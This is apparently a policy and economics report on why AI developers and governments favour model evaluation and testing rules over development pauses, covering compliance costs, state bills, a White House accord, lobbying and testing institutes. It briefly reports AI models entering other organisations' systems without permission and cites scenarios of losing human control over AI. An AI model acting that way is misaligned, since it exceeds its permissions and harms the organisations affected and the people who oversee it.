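*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values computing capacity that is not yet running at the rental price of an Nvidia H100 chip, $2.40 an hour. The study concerns data centers waiting for electricity, but the same price gives a rough value for K. If a pause left 100,000 H100s idle for six months, the loss would be about $1.05 billion. The price would probably fall if every developer tried to rent out its spare chips at once.

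During a pause, a developer could use many of its idle chips to serve customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that devotes half its computing power to making its models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to serving customers. In one version of a pause, all of that power goes to customers. On Gan's assumptions, this would at first raise the monthly value of customers' service by about half, but customers would lose out later because improved models would arrive late.

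Anthropic has committed to spending so much on computing that it would struggle to give up growth. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Spread evenly, that half would be roughly $50 billion every six months, more than the $33 billion the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. A pause that slowed its growth for long could therefore threaten both its profits and its ability to pay its bills.

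The wider industry has made similar bets. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. The $11.75 billion pause in the example equals about six days of that spending. A pause would still be expensive for the developer that bears it, but the planned spending shows how much investment already depends on AI continuing to improve and sell. An audit costing $1 million would hardly affect such plans.

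R, the position lost to rivals, is the hardest term to estimate. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. By those estimates, a six-month pause that the rival ignored would give it about half the time it needs to catch up. If the pause bound every competitor, R would be close to zero. R is usually smaller for evaluation rules because everyone selling in the same market has to meet them, although rivals elsewhere may not.

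### Penalties compared

A company deciding whether to obey a rule also has to weigh the maximum penalty. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which the company in the example earns in about eleven minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $1.41 billion on annual turnover of $47 billion. A model that adds 10 percent to income would take about 110 days to bring in that much, so the EU fine could exceed what the company would gain by skipping a shorter delay.

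Some of the penalties proposed in Congress would cost a company less than obeying. Fines under Senator Hawley's evaluation bill would start at $1 million a day, and the model in the example would earn almost thirteen times that. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day exceeds the income from that one model, but an order to shut down every product would cost the company $129 million a day. A company that defied such an order would also risk losing customers and government contracts, so its decision would not depend on the fine alone.

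Other sanctions have no fixed cost. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would cost the example company $12.9 million a day. The prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill go further because executives cannot pass them on to shareholders.

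Neither formula includes the cost of unpredictable intervention. After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. He expected the two sides to settle quickly and then clash again within weeks. A company about to sell shares may prefer a known testing schedule to occasional surprise orders, even if the schedule costs more on average.

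### When evaluation becomes expensive

An evaluation can cost a developer far more if it delays the model. The Future Society assumed that evaluating a 10²⁶ model internally would take five extra staff a little over five months, and it counted only their salaries. That is the right measure if the work runs alongside development. But if the model in the worked example had to wait for the evaluators to finish, the delay would cost about $2.1 billion, some three thousand times their pay. Developers therefore have far more reason to contest the length of a review than the price of a test.

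In the last row of the table, a six-month review of a model that would have added 50 percent to income costs $11.75 billion, the same as the six-month pause. Short delays also add up. A company that released four such models a year and waited 90 days for each would lose about $23 billion, even if every model eventually passed.

### Smaller companies

Fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller budget. The Future Society estimates that documentation and quality management cost the same €360,000 for every model. This is one reason compliance costs, as a share of investment, are about nineteen times as high for the smallest models in its study as for the largest.

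Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller companies by setting thresholds. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that when lawmakers and regulators first proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in 2023, training such a model cost roughly $100 million, so any company above it was well funded. As computing gets cheaper, however, a fixed threshold gradually covers companies with less money. California addressed this with a $500 million revenue test, which New York also adopted. According to CSIS, Michigan's bill would instead cover a developer that spent $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million on its models over a year. It could therefore reach companies with little revenue.

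A pause could be even harder on a new company. An established developer could keep selling its products during the pause, but a start-up still training its first model would have to pay staff and computing bills with no income. If investors lost patience, a six-month pause could end the business, so the start-up could lose more than six months of growth.

### The harm a company does not count

A company deciding whether to accept a delay would count its full cost, but only the part of the prevented damage that the company expected to pay for through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The American frontier bills that CSIS compared use more than $1 billion in damage as one mark of a catastrophe, close to the $1.16 billion that a 90-day delay costs in the example. If all the damage were counted, the delay would break even on this simple reckoning if it were certain to prevent $1.16 billion of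 damage, or if it lowered the risk of $100 billion of damage by about 1.2 percentage points.

A company's losses from delay can be larger or smaller than society's. Customers keep the money they would have spent on the new model and may spend it elsewhere, but they lose any benefit the model would have given them beyond its price. A delayed medical discovery, for example, could be worth much more to patients than to the company whose model made it.

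Gan reports the social costs and benefits separately. In the model's numerical scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. One policy puts all computing power into safety research for a year, then resumes development and gives safety research whatever computing power development does not need. This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of services over five years, but all of it over the first two. Under another policy, they lose about 4 percent over five years and about half over the first two.

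The risk figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, so the scenario cannot show that a pause would be worthwhile. Whether its service losses seem acceptable depends on the period considered. A government planning over decades might accept losing most of two years' services for a safer result, while a company with computing bills due next quarter could fail before the benefits arrived.

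## Why do AI companies accept, and sometimes ask for, evaluation rules?

The low cost of an audit explains why a frontier developer might accept one, but not why some developers have campaigned for rules that bind them. Economists have long explained this sort of behaviour in less flattering terms than the companies do. The closest thing to a test of these explanations comes from California, where the same governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another by the same senator.

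### What capture theory predicts

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly serves their interests, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. A government can forbid newcomers to enter a market, which no company can do, and politicians supply such favours in return for votes and money. The public rarely resists because each consumer loses too little to organise, while each company may gain a great deal. Stigler tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which railroads wanted low and farmers wanted high. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads.

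Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a narrower mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $4 to its smaller rivals', and the rivals pass on enough of that increase to raise the market price by $3. The large company then earns $2 more on every unit. If its sales hold steady, it gains whenever the price rises by more than its unit cost does.

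If AI developers had captured the lawmaking process, they would help write the rules and ask for ones that keep newcomers out, especially licensing. If the largest developers wanted to raise their rivals' costs, they would favour expensive rules and dislike exemptions for small companies, while smaller companies would oppose the rules. A third possibility is that companies support rules that cost them little and oppose expensive ones, regardless of how the rules affect their rivals.

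### One author, one governor, two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the final text of each.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold; heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
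| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Before training | Safety plan, cybersecurity protections and a means of shutdown already in place | No duty |
| Safety plan | Redacted copy published; full copy open to the attorney general | Published, with redactions allowed |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent |
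| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Must check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation that causes or threatens harm, 30 percent for later ones | $1 million per violation |
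| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 leaves out almost every clause of SB 1047 that could have delayed or stopped a model. It keeps the written plan, the incident reports and the whistleblower protection in some form, and adds a requirement that large developers send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only inside the company. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the cap in SB 53.

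OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. Meta, which let anyone download its models, warned that the bill would discourage such releases. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill.

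Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta did not endorse it beforehand, but both spoke well of it afterwards. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed it.

These positions don't fit easily with Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs. SB 1047 was the more expensive bill, and its fixed costs would have been hardest on the smallest companies it covered, yet the biggest developers fought it. Salop and Scheffman could correctly reply that a rule isn't worth having if it costs the company too much, but this makes their theory hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that companies resist expensive rules.

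Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53 is also aimed at the largest models, and its revenue test narrows its main duties further. His stated objection therefore cannot explain why he signed it, and the clauses missing from SB 53 are a better explanation.

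Other things had also changed in that year. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency rules. Congress had come close to freezing state AI laws, which gave a governor with national ambitions a reason to act first. More developers had also published safety plans, so the same duty required less new work from them. The comparison fits the view that a safety law passes more easily once it can no longer stop anything, but these changes happened together and nobody can say how much each one mattered.

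### The same cuts in New York

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after removing its audit requirement. The bill still barred large developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a text closer to California's. She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and borrowed much of California's wording. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

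So California and New York both ended up with laws that lack the clause that could have kept a finished model off the market. New York's law isn't fully independent evidence, though, because Governor Hochul could consult California's text.

### Rules that match existing practice

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and several other developers already did. It added that without a legal duty, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures. On this account, a careful company wants the law because it stops less careful rivals from saving money by doing less of this work.

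There is good evidence that the practices came before the laws. The White House (2024) announced in July that Apple had joined 15 other companies in making voluntary AI safety commitments to President Biden. The Oxford study of the EU's code of practice also supports this conclusion.

This motive explains support for published plans better than support for audits. A developer that hires an outside evaluator today can choose the evaluator, decide what it may examine, and end the arrangement. A compulsory audit takes away some of those choices, and neither California nor New York kept an audit requirement. Companies with this motive can also be expected to resist any rule that requires more than they already do, so a legislature that relied on their consent would mostly write into law what they had already decided to do.

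### Public trust and the White House Accord

Companies often say they want rules so that the public will trust them. After President Trump's voluntary testing order in June 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks made through democratic institutions would promote accountability and public trust, according to Fortune (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September.

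The industry had reason to worry by then. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord, dated 29 September, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

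1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
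4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out.

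Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It began work in mid-October by telling developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, nine weeks after the companies signed, it met them to set dates for the first steps. CNA reported that, besides hiring an auditor, each company agreed to form its internal team by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

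A company that cared mainly about trust would want the public to believe its auditor and read the findings. None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, while Illinois's audit law at least requires it to publish a summary. Trust is probably a real motive, since all six companies sell to customers who read about the incidents, but so far it has led to promises that are easy to make.

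### A hand in the standards

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and one of the force's leaders, may let them create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

A company can benefit from helping to write a standard even if nobody enforces it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed them. If someone later sues a developer for negligence, the developer can point to the standard it followed, and it will be more comfortable doing so if it helped write that standard.

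Companies influenced the terms of the June 2026 testing order. A draft from May gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. Trump put off signing that version after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the version he signed allowed 30 days, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the signed order. If a developer held its model back for the whole review, the 60 days saved would be worth about $770 million to the company in the earlier worked example, which is a strong reason to negotiate a shorter review without opposing the testing itself.

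Stigler's theory fits better here than it did in California. But companies can join a drafting process and still lose arguments, as they did over outside evaluation in the EU's code of practice. Competitors also take a legal risk by working together. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. OpenAI has been lobbying for antitrust protection when competitors share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

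### Smaller rivals

Critics of Anthropic suspect that it wants regulation to gain an advantage over its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, said in Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

The arithmetic partly supports this suspicion. A $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and about 0.002 percent for one that earns $47 billion. Such fixed costs won't change the price of an AI product much, but they could discourage a company from entering the market.

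The laws that companies have backed in California and New York don't yet burden start-ups, because their revenue tests exempt nearly all small companies. Anthropic's proposal for a federal transparency law, published in July 2025, would also have exempted smaller developers, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to burden start-ups.

The camps also do not divide by size in the way the theory predicts. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, so its opposition fits the theory. But Meta and Google, which are far larger than Anthropic, were on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz in 2024. When Anthropic came to favor SB 1047, it was one of the smaller companies the bill would have covered. The suspicion would be more plausible if developers backed licensing again, as OpenAI did in 2023, or if they opposed raising thresholds as training got cheaper.

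### Preemption as the price

A developer that sells in every American state could face fifty different safety laws. One federal law would be simpler to follow, so companies may accept federal requirements to avoid state ones.

OpenAI proposed a bargain of this kind in March 2025, in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan. Companies would voluntarily work with the federal government and give it access to their models in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal testing center. The draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would make a similar trade, requiring regular audits in exchange for preemption.

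In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's position now included compulsory outside audits, although two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. Because the rules it wants are national, they could replace stricter ones in Illinois or elsewhere. A company can also accept audits without accepting that an auditor or official may block a model. How much this change matters depends on what the auditor could see, who would choose the auditor and what would follow from a bad report.

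Not every company wants federal law to preempt state laws. Amodei argued publicly against the ten-year freeze on state laws that Congress considered in 2025, and Anthropic has funded advocacy for stronger safeguards. A federal audit bill that left state laws alone would test the companies that do want preemption. If a company supported the audit only when preemption was attached, that would show it wanted preemption rather than the audit.

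### Money on both sides

Campaign filings show how divided the industry is. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it raised $50.3 million between August and December 2025, including $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman. The report does not list OpenAI as a donor. The committee passed $10 million to two affiliates, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's two founders.

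The network wants a single, lighter set of national AI rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs, is on the other side and favours stronger safeguards. At the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Earle puts Anthropic's gifts to the group at $40 million, in two payments. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the group could not spend the gifts on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. The stipulation may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

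Both sides spent most heavily on Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Think Big spent $8.3 million against him and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Sledge gives a somewhat lower total for the race, $21.3 million. Bores lost by 39 percent to 35.

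OpenAI had welcomed the law that Bores wrote, but its president was a leading donor to the network that campaigned against him. The president may have disagreed with the company, or may have objected to Bores more than to the law. Still, executives' political donations, as well as company statements, can help show what a developer wants from regulation.

Over the campaign up to 20 October, CNBC counted about $34 million spent by Leading the Future's network and $39 million by groups that wanted stronger safeguards. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Beyond federal races, however, Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

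The AI groups won few clear victories with this money. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate who led his race in early results.

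Lost races may not be the best measure of Leading the Future's influence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the group meant to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. Legislators deterred in this way would never write a bill, so election results would not show the effect. But legislators who do write safety laws can now expect rich allies too, which they could not in 2024.

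Lobbying is harder to interpret, because lobbyists must disclose the subjects they raised but not which side they took. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Infobae, using the companies' own disclosures, gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, although Nvidia used a different accounting method. OpenAI's topics included cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models and frameworks for safety oversight, but it could have been asking for rules on these subjects or trying to weaken them.

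### Belief in the danger

Some executives may simply think their products could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. None of them had an obvious commercial reason to tell customers that.

A sincere fear of AI does not by itself predict much about which rules a company will support. Altman's company and the parent of Hassabis's company both opposed SB 1047 fifteen months after that statement, though they may have thought the bill was bad for safety, as some people with no stake in the industry did.

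Anthropic's record is the best evidence that a company's support for rules can be sincere, because it supported the costlier California bill, with reservations, while its main competitors were fighting it. Its $40 million in political donations is weaker evidence, because the company takes in that much in seven and a half hours at the income in the earlier worked example. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful developer, so safety rules suit both its convictions and its brand, and outsiders can hardly tell which of the two is behind its support.

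OpenAI's change of position raises a similar doubt. It followed the Hugging Face breach, which could have made the company's leaders worry about their own models or about what Congress might do next. That same month, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future's network, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Either worry would also explain that decision.

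An executive who expected a catastrophe would presumably want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous model. Several of the companies' leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026. The Accord they signed at the end of that month commits them to finding and fixing problems, but it specifies no test result that would require a company to stop training.

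## Why do governments prefer testing AI to stopping it?

A government that tests AI models learns what they can do while its companies and armed forces keep the benefits of building them. A pause would give the government more time, but the country would lose some of those benefits, and officials would not learn anything new from the pause by itself. The United States and Britain have both changed governing party since they set up testing bodies in November 2023. The new leaders in each country renamed the body and narrowed its mission but kept it testing models.

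### What officials gain from a test

One gain from testing is early warning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws as well as find them, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Officials who see such a model before criminals can use it have time to warn banks and hospitals and to get the flaws fixed. President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws and coordinate the patches. Under the order, officials would also help choose the "trusted partners" who get an advanced model early, so that defenders could use it before attackers did.

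A pause that everyone obeyed would also keep new hacking tools out of circulation, but it could not have removed Mythos, which already existed, or the flaws that Mythos found. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that by May OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos in OpenAI's own tests and those of Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials who had studied Mythos would have had some idea of what to expect from the next such model.

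Through testing, a government also builds a staff that understands the technology. Without one, officials have to take a company's word for what its model can do. Building such a staff takes time, and Kahn notes that the experts at the US testing center did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills of the national security agencies. A government would need similar staff to decide which systems a pause should cover and when it should end, so hiring them makes sense whichever policy the government later chooses.

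Governments can also test AI while using it for growth and defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A government that believes both can look for dangers while its companies and armed forces keep using AI. Under a pause, it would have to give up better systems or exempt its own military, and rivals would notice the exemption.

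What officials learn from tests is still patchy. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. An evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

### The American testing body

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including the results of safety tests. Within days the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart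 tested models from both companies later that year.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the compulsory reports. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it without the order. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

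Trump had therefore removed a duty on companies but kept CAISI, an office they could choose to work with. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more to do, including evaluating frontier models for national security risks. An administration with no interest in frontier risks could have closed such a small office without much political damage.

CAISI's tests were also useful in the American rivalry with China. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, concluding that they trailed the best American models and were easier for attackers to hijack. Trump's officials could use that result to promote American products abroad.

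### Britain's change of name

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the British AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that replaced it in 2024 kept the institute and, in February 2025, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented this as a sharper focus on security and said the institute's work would not change. The changes in the two countries were similar:

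| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute |
| What officials dropped | The terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in instructions to partner researchers | Work on bias and freedom of speech |
| What they added | Assessing foreign AI systems; opposing foreign rules that burden American companies | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office |
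| What continued | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Similar tests, and research on models escaping human control |

On the day of the name change, the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. A government that tests a model and may also buy it has good reason to look for faults, but also a reason to want the model on the market.

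Britain also has a motive that the United States lacks. Most frontier developers are American, so a British pause would reach little beyond Google DeepMind's work in London. Testing lets Britain learn about models it has no power to stop. Parliament has not made access to the models compulsory, so the institute depends on the companies' consent and has reason to stay on good terms with them.

### How much survival proves

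In autumn 2026 the American center was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had begun sending informal reports to the White House. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money.

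With no permanent head and no public reports, the center has kept its place in government but lost some of its independence. That makes it a weaker public safeguard, but officials who want early warning for themselves don't need it to publish. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still building public tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a programme NIST opened in July grades models in selected areas on data that only the programme provides.

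The center's survival shows that leaders with very different politics found testing useful. Public offices often outlast the reasons for creating them, and one this small is easy to overlook in a federal budget, but Trump's officials reviewed Biden's AI policy and kept the center while throwing out the compulsory part. Because they were deciding only how much testing to keep, their choice is much weaker evidence of how they would have weighed testing against a pause.

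### The order of June 2026

The administration drew up its own plan for testing models before release only after Mythos appeared. Anthropic was sharing the model only with the government and selected companies that maintain critical software. Kahn, citing press reports, says the White House then blocked Anthropic on national security grounds from giving more companies access. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model.

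On 21 May, Trump was due to sign the draft order with the voluntary 90-day review. He called off the signing hours beforehand, when some of the technology executives the White House had invited were already on their way. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He also feared that the order could be a "blocker" for the economy, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*.

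Trump signed the order, number 14409, twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, except that the signed one cuts the review window to 30 days. In both versions, the window runs up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", although many news reports described it as a wait before public release. If a company gave its model to banks and utilities a month before the public launch, the government could have it 60 days before the public did. The order sets no minimum, so a company could also offer the government a week or no early access.

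Lennett's comparison also shows that the licensing clause was already in the May draft, so the late lobbying did not produce it. Under the clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that drafters included it to calm fears of government overreach. When Kevin Hassett compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked the idea.

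The clause only prevents officials from treating that section of the order as authority to license models. Congress could still pass a licensing law. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and in the same month the administration used one of them, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models.

### Who asked for the changes

The texts show what changed, but accounts of who asked for the changes rest mostly on anonymous sources. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has the best-documented role. According to The Decoder, which draws on reports in the Washington Post and Politico, he first indicated that he could accept the draft, then raised objections the night before the signing and called Trump the next morning.

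The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are in dispute. The Washington Post reported that their calls also helped persuade Trump. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News. Axios reported that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but this does not establish whether he had already decided. The critics also had allies inside the government, including officials at the National Economic Council, which Hassett directs, and staff in the vice president's office, according to Semafor.

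Gulf News and The Decoder both report that unnamed technology companies wanted a 14-day window. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, citing Politico, reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported voluntary vetting, so the industry was not united against the order. It is unclear how officials settled on 30 days, which is much closer to 14 than to 90.

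According to Mint, Sacks warned that companies would feel obliged to seek clearance whatever the order said, that reviews could delay even small updates, and that a later president could use the system more harshly. Officials answered that the order didn't cover small updates and wouldn't bind a later president. The first objection was harder to answer, because even without such an order the White House had already stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos. A company might well doubt that it could ignore a government request.

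Shortening the window did not resolve that objection either, but Trump signed the order anyway. His change of mind is hard to explain from the text alone. He may have wanted to remove the extra days of delay, or the concession may just have given him a way to sign an order he had already rejected in public.

Government agencies also fought over the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to lead it, while the intelligence agencies wanted the responsibility themselves, according to a Washington Post report cited by Kahn. Under the final order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the design of the framework. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, and the order does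 not mention CAISI.

So the administration expanded testing while making it more secret and narrowing its focus towards cyberattacks. Agencies compete for such work because it brings them staff, influence and access to new technology. Enforcing a pause would also give an agency work, but it would be less attractive because the agency would have to keep refusing companies whose products the rest of the government wanted.

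### Europe and China have other aims

The EU's AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and basic rights while encouraging people to use AI they can trust. The EU can make evaluation a legal duty because American developers want to sell to its large market. But European leaders also want to catch up with them, and in February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. A pause only in Europe would leave it further behind, and a worldwide pause would preserve the gap that the investment is meant to close.

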